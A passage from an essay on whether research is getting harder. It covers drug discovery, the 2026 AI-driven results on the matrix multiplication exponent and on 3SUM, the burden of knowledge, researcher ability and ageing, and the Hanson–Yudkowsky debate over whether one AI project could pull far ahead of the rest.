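- Researchers relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins.

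Of the four causes, competition from old drugs is the closest to exhaustion, because each successful drug leaves less reason to look for another. This competition does not mean that chemists have run out of molecules. Governments and companies could reverse the other three, at least in principle.

Scannell has since focused on how well tests in cells and animals predict what will happen in patients. This is perhaps the main bottleneck, according to the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*. A simple model shows why it matters. Suppose compounds' test scores and true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.4. The top scorer among 1,000 compounds is about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the test, but its expected true quality is only 0.4 times that, or about 1.3. Testing a million compounds raises the expected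 quality to about 1.9. A test with a correlation of 0.6 would achieve the same with only 1,000 compounds.

This could explain why drugs became more expensive to discover even as testing became much cheaper. Scannell has also argued that the most predictive tests fall out of use because they lead to good drugs, which reduce demand for more drugs of that kind. Companies then turn to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the available tests predict poorly.

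The decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending stopped around 2010. American regulators approved about 22 new drugs a year in 2005–10 and about 50 a year in 2018–25. Spending also rose, but Scannell and three co-authors reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that new drugs per dollar had been increasing since 2010. Roughly half of recent approvals are for rare diseases, which often require smaller trials, so the count probably overstates the benefit to patients. Even if approvals per dollar have doubled since 2010, they are still about a fiftieth of their 1950 level.

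### Matrix multiplication

Research on multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) seemed nearly exhausted until 2026. The product of two n-by-n matrices contains n² numbers, each a sum of n products, so the textbook method takes n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that is enough for very large matrices, ignoring constant factors. It cannot be below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers.

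In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works for larger matrices, because we can divide each one into four blocks and treat the blocks as single numbers. Doubling the number of rows then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as the number of rows raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81, instead of 3. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

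| Year | Best known exponent | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | Textbook method |
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen |
| 1979 | 2.780 | Bini and colleagues |
| 1981 | 2.522 | Schönhage |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2014 | 2.372864 | Le Gall |
| 2020 | 2.372860 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | 2.371177 | Outside researchers |
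| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

After 1990, researchers mostly refined one approach, called the laser method, and the best known exponent for matrix multiplication fell by only about 0.004 in 34 years. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that this approach was nearing its limit. Andris Ambainis and two colleagues had proved in 2014 that a broad family of such methods could never get below about 2.308. Many researchers still believed that the true exponent was 2, but they didn't know how to reach it.

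An OpenAI model found a different approach using polynomials. The product of two polynomials with ten coefficients each has only 19 coefficients, so we can work it out from its values at 19 points. That takes 19 multiplications instead of 100. The model showed how to transfer savings of this kind to matrices, but its proof did not construct an algorithm.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied one a few weeks later. The method obtains c + 2 polynomial products from only c multiplications of polynomials. It adds up terms that mostly cancel, as in (p − q) + (q − r) = p − r, and fits an extra product into the space this leaves. The polynomials have to be slightly longer, which uses up part of the saving. With enough repetitions, the method reaches any exponent above

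(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This equals about 2.367 for c = 10, 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. Even c = 10 beats every result from the laser method.

Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, and Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, also re-proved the result and extended it from complex numbers to every number system in which division works. Amanov and colleagues also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients could give an exponent below 9/4.

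At the pace of 1990–2024, an improvement of this size would have taken about 1,000 years, which makes it one of the largest discontinuities on record by AI Impacts' measure. But at the average pace since 1969, it would have taken only about 16 years, so the size of the jump depends heavily on the choice of trend.

In November, OpenAI proved that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. The argument, outlined in Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, begins with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to find repeated entries. If the exponent were below 9/4, mathematicians could compress many such networks into one too small to do the job. According to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes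 at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions, which is about three million for 1,024 rows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the number 9/4 than by a proof that the exponent was above 2. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has claimed that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's computer-checked result.

Decades of tiny gains meant that the laser method was near its limit, but the true limit of the exponent was about 0.12 lower. Anyone who took the flat stretch after 1990 as the top of the field's S-curve would have been wrong, even though many talented people worked on the problem throughout.

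A proved lower bound also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, so no future researcher or AI system, however capable, will find an exponent of 2.2. The proof settles only the exponent, so there is still plenty of room for practical improvements. The constant factors in Pass's algorithm are so large that nobody could use it. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice.

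### Two hardness assumptions and the Fourier transform

Computer scientists had also come to treat a lack of progress as evidence that certain problems were hard. Textbook methods take about n² steps to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero (the 3SUM problem) and about n³ to find the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network. After decades of only slight improvements, researchers assumed that neither exponent could fall and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

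*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both assumptions, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves only about 1% of the steps, before allowing for constant factors. Its importance is theoretical, because researchers had found many ways to convert one problem into another to show that they were hard, and these conversions now turn one faster algorithm into faster algorithms for many problems.

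Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, whose main ingredients had been available since 1981 and 1982. Claude found that an old method for multiplying long, thin matrices could skip most of the work when only some entries of the answer matter. Two leading experts, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had come close, trying similar approaches with other formulas without success. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) has since made the argument simpler.

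The standard fast algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, dates from 1965 and takes about n log n steps for a signal of n samples. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI found a faster method and proved a limit on how efficiently a circuit can compute the transform, even if the circuit reuses calculations across several signals.

### New ideas or a new searcher

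OpenAI's proof that the matrix exponent is at most 9/4 was among the 722 manuscripts the company published on 6 October 2026. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372, using an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution.

This is about 9% of the problems, but we can't treat it as a success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. OpenAI also did not release the list of failures, which the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked for. That list would help show whether the remaining problems have anything in common, such as requiring a theory that does not exist yet. OpenAI withdrew three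 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI revised another 14.

If a new searcher was mainly working through an old list, many of the solutions should rely on existing methods, and some clearly do. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 sets of results and often found established theorems applied in new settings. For example, the model used a 1983 theorem about a certain kind of function to settle a famous question about Thompson's group F, an algebraic object.

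In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major mathematics problems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two other models then solved one of the ten in ordinary chat sessions. Knowing that a problem is solvable makes it easier, but their success still suggests a backlog of proofs that any sufficiently capable searcher could have found by looking in the right way.

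There is also evidence of new ideas. Of the 38 entries in Xie's tables, 28 contain something new, or close to it, and the other ten only combine or refine known methods. These judgements are provisional, because AI systems did the initial reading and the literature searches were incomplete. Xie also chose famous problems, which may need more new ideas than typical ones. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the largest in modern mathematics, but at least one of the new tools has already been useful elsewhere. Xie reports using a lemma from a proof about simple three-layer circuits to obtain a result for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

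The model also proved another important result, apparently without being asked to. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it in the middle of the proof while reading the November matrix paper. The result shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeated entries grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had sought a bound of this kind for general circuits since the early 1970s, but OpenAI had not mentioned it in its announcement.

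The 2026 results therefore seem to come mostly from much better search, although the model also invents new tools as it works. Further attempts on the remaining 3,600 or so problems will show which matters more. If the model has mostly been solving problems that existing methods could already handle, a second attempt with the same model and budget should solve far fewer. If its new tools matter more, access to the October results should help it solve problems on which it previously failed.

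A searcher will also run short of problems eventually if it solves them faster than anyone poses new ones. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some mathematicians have stopped including open conjectures in their papers to keep AI systems from taking them. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the October problems itself, which would mean the list of problems can grow without human help.

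Solved problems are also an imperfect measure of progress. The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that mathematicians reward solutions as a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI received the rewards without providing much understanding. The quick re-proofs of the matrix result show that people can extract understanding from such work, but most of the 372 sets of results have not yet received as much attention.

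### Why mathematics may be different

Mathematics suits automated search unusually well. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* notes that mathematical answers are either right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes during training. A model can also check a formal proof by computer before anyone else sees it, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026) quotes Aaronson, who hopes that the upheaval will stay within "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems."

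In the model of drug testing, the gain from a larger search depends on how reliable the test is. With a perfect test, searching a million candidates instead of a thousand improves the expected quality of the chosen candidate by about 1.6 standard deviations. If test results have a correlation of only 0.4 with true quality, the gain is about 0.65, and confirming it requires trials in patients. An AI system that proposes a thousand times as many molecules would therefore help drug research much less than it would help a field with perfect tests. It could do more by improving the tests. Scannell's OECD essay cites work by Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano, who argue that better decisions about which compounds to pursue would be worth more than faster or cheaper research.

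## Whether the way research is done explains the decline

Scannell and his colleagues blamed the rising cost of new drugs partly on careless spending by companies and stricter demands from regulators, neither of which affects how many useful molecules exist. Output per researcher could likewise fall in a field with as many discoveries left as ever, if researchers started research later, became less able on average, grew older, crowded one another out or avoided risks. The market explanation for slow growth is different because it concerns what happens to inventions after they are made.

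### More to learn before starting

Scientists have to learn what others have found before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who devised the recipe model) calls this the burden of knowledge. Knowledge can't be handed over as quickly as a machine can be sold, because everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns slowly. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower subject, which makes them depend on colleagues. In *As Science Evolves*, Jones models the problem as the share of the literature one person can know, Q/N, where Q is the number of papers that person has time to learn and N is the number that exist. When the literature grows by 4% a year, this share halves about every 17 years.

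In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), Benjamin Jones looked for signs of this burden in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between consecutive patents. Jones also found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors by looking up their names and postcodes on a public website. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

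Jones also compared technologies with one another and found that the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 categories, from furniture to nuclear technology. Team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. He argues that few people would enter a field that took years longer to learn but paid no better, so people train for about as long in every field and specialise more in fields where there is more to know.

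These changes look too small to explain most of the decline in research productivity. If each invention took 35% more people by 1999 than in 1975, and inventors lost 1.6 years of a forty-year career, inventions per person would have fallen by about 29%. At the average pace Bloom and colleagues measured for the American economy, research productivity falls by about 72% in 24 years. The 29% figure leaves out any harm from narrower expertise, which is harder to measure.

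Critics object that new knowledge can replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Astronomers once spent years learning the epicycles, or circles upon circles, that Ptolemy's followers used to predict where planets would appear. After Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, students could skip nearly all of this. People also benefit from knowledge they never learn. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. So newcomers have to learn less than the number of existing papers suggests, but this does not explain why inventors started later and formed larger teams.

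Worse institutions could explain the decline, if established academics control the grants and keep raising the requirements for newcomers. But Jones found that teams grew in all 36 patent categories and for every type of patent owner, including companies and governments, so universities cannot be the only cause.

Patent counts raise a harder problem for Jones's theory. He cited earlier findings that patents per research worker had fallen, as the burden of knowledge would predict. But Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar had risen, which is hard to reconcile with a growing burden unless a patent now takes less invention than it used to.

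### A larger and less selective profession

Guzey and colleagues tried to explain away the chip result by assuming that the typical researcher had become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) tried to estimate the change in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. The number of American researchers grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the people best suited to research were mostly doing it already, the newcomers would have been less able on average.

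Suppose a country has 100 researchers who each solve ten problems a year, and then hires another 500 who solve four each. The total rises from 1,000 problems a year to 3,000, but the average per researcher falls from ten to five, even though no problem has become harder and the original researchers work as well as ever.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, which corrects for a fall in researchers' average ability only if the wage comes from a group whose average ability has not changed. If researchers in the example earn $10,000 per problem, total spending rises from $10 million to $30 million while the average wage falls from $100,000 to $50,000. Dividing spending by the average wage gives 100 researchers at first and 600 later, although effort adjusted for ability has only tripled. Bloom and colleagues used the wages of college-educated men, a group that also became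 less selective as more people went to college.

Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from their pay, because nobody measured it directly in 1960. Researchers' earnings became more unequal, as we would expect if less able people had joined the profession. People who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average. From these patterns, Ekerdt and Wu estimated that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Nearly all of the fall came from the expansion of college education, since the share of graduates who do research went down.

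Later estimates range more widely. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate the fall at 52.6% for 1960–2021, and at 37.6% when the model treats immigrants separately and starts in 1970. Noahpinion quotes these two estimates as a range of 37% to 53%.

Even a halving of researchers' ability leaves much of the decline unexplained. If the number of researchers grew sixfold while productivity growth stayed the same, output per researcher fell to a sixth of its earlier level. After adjusting for the halving of ability, it still fell to about a third.

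The effect on forecasts is larger, because average ability stops falling once the share of people doing research stops rising. Without an adjustment for ability, Ekerdt and Wu's data imply a β (the measure of how fast research gets harder) of about 1.8. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology would then improve by about 0.56% a year in the long run. The adjustment lowers β to about 1 and raises the forecast to about 1% a year.

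The estimate's main weakness is that it depends heavily on the rise in earnings inequality. Pay became more unequal across much of the American economy for reasons other than ability, such as technology that lets the best performers serve larger markets. But other evidence points the same way. In two national surveys of young Americans that began in 1979 and 1997, those who became scientists and engineers had lower test scores in the later group. Inventors who began patenting in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who began in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent, although Ekerdt and Wu warn that this gap could partly reflect experience. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, whose work they discuss, found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark fell substantially when the country expanded its programmes.

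### Older scientists

In May 2026, Haochuan Cui and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. They found that older scientists combine earlier work in more unusual ways but write fewer disruptive papers (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). Lingfei Wu, a co-author, told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that ageing people "are not less creative, they are just creative differently".

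They attribute this partly to nostalgia. The paper a scientist cites most often usually dates from around the start of their career, and the average age of the papers they cite rises by about a month with each career year. In an earlier draft, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans also found that fields with a higher share of veteran scientists took up new topics more slowly. Ageing tended to come before the slowdown, but they acknowledge that this does not establish that ageing caused it.

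The finding about disruption relies on the disputed citation score, which can change with citing habits alone. The finding about older references doesn't rely on that score, but a paper that cites old work can still contain new ideas.

The study's evidence on retirement is weaker still. After 1994, American universities could no longer force professors to retire at 70, while British academics had to retire at 65 until 2011, according to Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*. Cui and his co-authors concluded that ending forced retirement led American scientists to cite older work than their British peers. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. In Web of Science data for 1995–2024, the average reference was 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 in British ones. France, Germany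 and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet their papers do not score as more disruptive than American ones.

Deaths are a better test than retirement rules because scientists rarely choose when they die. A study of nearly 500 star life scientists who died prematurely found that innovation in their subfields increased afterwards, compared with the subfields of similar stars who lived. This suggests eminent scientists can hold a field back, perhaps without meaning to.

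Whether older scientists themselves discover less depends on whether we count per paper or per person. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008) studied 13,680 professors in Quebec. The average impact of their papers fell until they were 50 to 55, but the number of highly cited papers per professor kept rising until retirement. The second figure matters more for explaining output per researcher, and it gives no sign that ageing is to blame. However, it may overstate how well scientists do as they age. Yu, Marschke and colleagues examined 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that quality declines throughout a career, which is easy to miss because abler scientists keep publishing for longer.

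The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Steimer dates the accelerated ageing of American science to the end of mandatory retirement in 1994, but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had been falling since the 1930s.

### Crowded fields

A field's size may also slow its progress. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) and found that when a field publishes more papers each year, a growing share of citations goes to papers that are already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers hardly changes.

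One proposed explanation for the decline is that scientists have limited attention. A scientist who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only 0.2% of one that publishes 100,000. Readers who cannot keep up rely on famous papers, and authors present their work as an addition to those papers so that reviewers can quickly see where it fits. A good new idea may then go unnoticed because too many others are published at the same time. If so, hiring more scientists could slow a field's progress even when much remains to be discovered.

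However, a field that had already answered its basic questions would look much the same. Fields usually grow as they mature, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of having already found the main results. The list of famous papers can also stay stable while discovery continues, because many of those papers describe methods. Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein remained the most cited paper in science for decades while molecular biology changed radically.

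### Careers that reward safe projects

Suppose a scientist has six years to earn a permanent job. A safe project has a 90% chance of producing three ordinary papers, and a risky one has a 5% chance of producing a discovery worth 100 ordinary papers. On average, the risky project is worth 5 papers to science and the safe one is worth 2.7. But the risky project leaves the scientist with nothing to show 95% of the time, so most people would sensibly choose the safe one.

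The neuroscientist Tim Requarth argues in Persuasion magazine that biomedical researchers face this choice constantly. Only around 10% of their grant applications succeed, and universities judge them on what is easy to count, such as papers and grant money. In a Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 69% said that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. A former official of the National Institutes of Health told an interviewer that scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration and receive their first major independent grant at an average age of 45.

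Two studies of careers suggest that the system penalises other useful behaviour. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), which covers 3 million scientists, found that those who kept moving into unfamiliar fields stayed innovative for longer but published fewer papers. Such scientists are becoming rarer. *Larger teams in academic research worsen career prospects, study finds* (University of Kansas) reports that large teams make it hard to tell who did what, so young scientists struggle to show how good they are. Specialisation therefore does extra damage if it forces people into teams where their talent is hard to recognise.

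More patient funding seems to help. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tolerates early failure and supports biologists for years at a time. The economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues compared the institute's scientists with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants, and found that the institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. But the institute may have chosen people whose promise did not yet show in their records.

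None of this evidence measures how many discoveries caution has prevented, or whether caution has increased enough to account for the decline. Grants and academic promotion also cannot explain why research productivity fell at chipmakers, or at companies in Germany and China.

AI tools have so far strengthened some of these incentives. Requarth describes a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, who analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%, and researchers engaged with one another's work 22% less, probably because the tools need large datasets and so draw people towards questions for which data already exist.

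Some of the apparent gains to individuals may arise because scientists who were already productive adopted the new tools first. The narrowing is modest, and it was found among people using AI for parts of their work, so it may be weak evidence about AI systems that choose and run projects themselves. Evans also co-authored this study, so the three papers on ageing, crowding and AI tools are less independent than they appear.

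### What would change if AI systems did the research

The burden of knowledge would shrink the most. Developers can train a model once and copy it, so every copy starts with the same knowledge. Noahpinion predicts that AI systems will reach the frontier of a field extremely quickly and change direction more easily than people do. Some of the burden would remain where knowledge is not written down, such as how to keep a delicate cell culture alive.

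The selection effect would disappear if the researchers were copies of one model, because adding copies does not lower their average ability. But the copies may have the same ideas and repeat one another's work, which would mean a low λ in the growth equation. Ekerdt and Wu treat this kind of loss as permanent, since it grows with the total number of researchers rather than their share of the population.

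AI models do not age or have careers to protect, but one trained mostly on published work might be as biased towards established ideas as a veteran scientist. Developers could at least retrain it. How crowded and cautious AI research became would depend on the people in charge. AI systems can read 100,000 papers a year, but they can also write far more than that, and someone still has to decide which results deserve an expensive follow-up. A company that wants quick, countable successes would direct its systems towards safe problems, just as a university does with its staff.

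Changing how research is done would not remove limits that lie in the subject itself. No researcher, human or AI, will find another element between hydrogen and uranium or push a single-layer silicon cell past its calculated efficiency limit. Where good designs are rare, AI systems could search faster, but each success would still take a rising number of trials unless they found a better way to choose what to try.

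AI systems could also help measure how much of the decline comes from the subject itself. Human researchers in 1971 and 2014 differed in training, ability, age and incentives, so nobody can cleanly compare what they achieved. A laboratory could keep one model unchanged and give it the latest results and the same budget every year to improve the best current chip design. If its percentage gains shrank each year, changes in the researchers could not be the reason.

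## Whether one project can get far ahead of the rest

Rising difficulty slows every project in a field, so it does not determine how far one project could get ahead of the others. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, debated this question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one project might build an AI that improved itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, possibly within weeks. Hanson also expected rapid change once AI could replace most workers, but he thought many projects would advance together.

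### Hanson's argument

Hanson's case has three premises:

- Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements.
- Many different groups make those improvements.
- Each group soon learns or copies what the others have found.

Suppose 20 projects each make 5 equally useful improvements a year and copy 80% of what the others find. Every project then gains 81 improvements a year, 5 of its own and 76 of the other 95. If one project doubles its own output to 10, it gains 86, while each of its rivals gains 85. Without copying, it would gain 10 and each rival would gain 5.

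In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson says that the performance of the best locomotive available has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, which smooths progress further. He accepts exceptions such as nuclear weapons. His account fits the historical trends described earlier, where large jumps contributed about 14% of progress.

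Small steps can still produce a sudden result. A reader commenting on Hanson's post points out that many of the improvements behind the first atomic bomb added nothing to its explosive power until they were combined, when it went from zero to about 22 kilotons.

Whether one project can get far ahead depends more on how easily rivals can copy its advances than on how large each advance is. A huge discovery gives no lasting lead if everyone copies it at once, while a firm that makes thousands of small improvements that rivals can't copy may end up with no competitors. For example, the Dutch company ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades solving the many problems of printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light. When chipmakers began mass production with this method around 2019, ASML was the only company selling the machines.

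### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky's main historical example was human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that natural selection had turned the ancestors of humans into people without needing ever more time or ever larger changes to the brain. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees have no science or industry. He inferred that improving a mind somewhat can make it far more capable.

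AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives two objections. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, not science, so human scientific ability could appear abruptly, which it would not have done if someone had been trying to produce it all along. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to better individual brains. Chimpanzees also could not copy human genes or read human books, while an AI company can hire its rivals' staff and read their papers. Humans' lead over chimpanzees therefore supports the possibility of a huge lead mainly where copying is impossible.

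Yudkowsky also argued that AI differs from earlier tools because it could improve its own ability to improve. Hanson answered in 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to build better tools. He argued that few investors would expect such a company to outgrow the world economy. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to make people, including its own researchers, better at solving problems. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse speeds up only a small part of a researcher's work and leaves the brain unchanged, so it did little to speed up further improvements.

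That reply is fair about the strength of the feedback, but a single project would get far ahead only if its rivals lacked the same feedback. If several companies can use AI to improve AI, they may all speed up together.

Yudkowsky's later example was AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that an AI can surpass the accumulated knowledge of a human field very quickly.

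Hanson compared this to a large earthquake, which should not much change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen. He said two such leaps in a row would be stronger evidence. Suppose a leap of this size is 50% likely in a given decade if AI progress is unusually lumpy and 25% likely if it is not. One leap then doubles the odds that progress is lumpy, and a leap in each of two decades quadruples them.

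DeepMind's large advance in Go gave it only a short lead, which fits Hanson's view of copying. DeepMind published its method, and about seven months later Facebook released a program built the same way that won all its games against top professionals.

Hanson was much less successful at predicting the overall pace of AI progress, which has been far faster than he expected. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because he expected progress to come in small, steady steps. The faster pace counts against his timing forecast but not against his separate claim that several projects would advance together.

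### A test based on citations

Hanson proposed a test that anyone could run on existing data. If machine-learning research is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of citations. Adjusted citation counts follow nearly the same curve in most fields, and Hanson predicted on Overcoming Bias that recent machine-learning papers would follow it too.

He also identified the test's main weakness, which is that scientists may cite a paper according to its rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. Suppose the three best advances in one field are worth 100, 10 and 1, and those in another are worth 3, 2 and 1. If scientists in both fields cite the best paper 60 times, the second 30 times and the third 10 times, the citation counts are identical even though the first field is far lumpier.

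Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields. But if citing habits shaped the curve, we would also expect many fields to look similar, because papers attract citations partly by already having many, regardless of what they contributed. Hanson later suggested comparing the value of patents across fields, which would be a more direct test.

The test is also weak evidence about who gets ahead. Rivals have usually read a highly cited paper, so citations could be very unequal even if everyone used the same discoveries. Citation counts also leave out advances that companies keep secret.

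### Simultaneous discovery

A better way to judge how much one project adds is to ask how soon someone else would have made the same discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone with the US patent office on 14 February 1876.

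In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases of multiple discovery. Two people or teams had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and between four and nine in the rest. Merton argued that this was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because others stop work when they see the result in print.

A list of shared discoveries cannot reveal how many discoveries only one person made. A simple model gives a rough idea. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who make it follows a Poisson distribution with some average μ. The model implies that

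cases with three discoverers / cases with two = μ/3

Merton lists 51 cases with three discoverers and 179 with two, a ratio of about 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. Cases with one discoverer should then be 2/μ, or about 2.3, times as common as cases with two, which makes about 420 of them, or roughly 60% of all discoveries made. The model is only approximate, since Merton's list has more cases with six discoverers than it predicts. Still, simultaneous discovery can be frequent even if most discoveries have a single discoverer.

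Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds (2020) studied disputes in which separate parties claimed the same invention at the American patent office at almost the same time. The rival inventors were 1.4 to 4 times as likely as otherwise similar pairs of inventors to live in the same area. This suggests that people who share local knowledge tend to reach the same ideas, and many leading AI companies have their main offices in or near San Francisco.

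If ten equally good teams each have a success rate of 5% a year, the expected wait for a discovery is 1/0.5 = 2 years. Without one team, it is 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 years, so each team brings the discovery forward by less than three months. A team ten times as productive as each of the other nine would bring it forward by about 14 months.

Small gains like these can add up if a project keeps its results secret. Suppose a project needs three months less than its rivals to make each of 20 discoveries, and each discovery depends on the last. The project ends up five years ahead if its rivals learn none of its results, but is never more than three months ahead if they learn each result immediately.

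Secrecy has produced leads of several years on single discoveries. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a new method of encryption in 1973. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method and announced it in 1977. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997, and by then the public version was protecting payments on the internet.

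### Testing the premises on AI

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, challenges the premise about small steps. The study, described in a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, compared two designs for language models. Before 2017, developers mostly used LSTMs, which process text one piece at a time. Most then switched to Transformers, which process many pieces in parallel.

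In a training run of 10^15 calculations, the modern Transformer did as well as an LSTM with 6.3 times as much computing. The advantage grew with the amount of computing, reaching 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 calculations. Extrapolated to 10^23 calculations, the total gain in efficiency exceeded 20,000-fold. Most of it came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, and the other changes added little.

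This makes progress in AI model design look much lumpier than Hanson expected. But the study included no LSTM experiments above 10^17 calculations, so its main result relies on a very long extrapolation. It also left out improvements made after a model's initial training and included no experiments on the effect of better data.

Better data may account for much of the remaining progress. The study's result implies a 2.23-fold gain in efficiency per year, while the post's best guess for all software progress is about tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50. The first figure is about a third of the second on a logarithmic scale, although the two estimates measure slightly different things. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, and filtering text or writing new training tasks seems more like Hanson's many small improvements. AI progress could therefore combine a few large changes in design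 with many small changes in data.

Neither of the two large changes gave its discoverers a lasting lead. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. DeepMind published the better balance of model size and data in 2022, and other developers adopted it. Hanson's conclusion held in these cases because other developers copied the changes, even though the changes were large.

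However, scale-dependent changes favour projects with more computing power. If two companies read the same paper, the one that can afford a larger training run gains more from it. A rich project might therefore pull ahead without discovering anything its rivals don't know.

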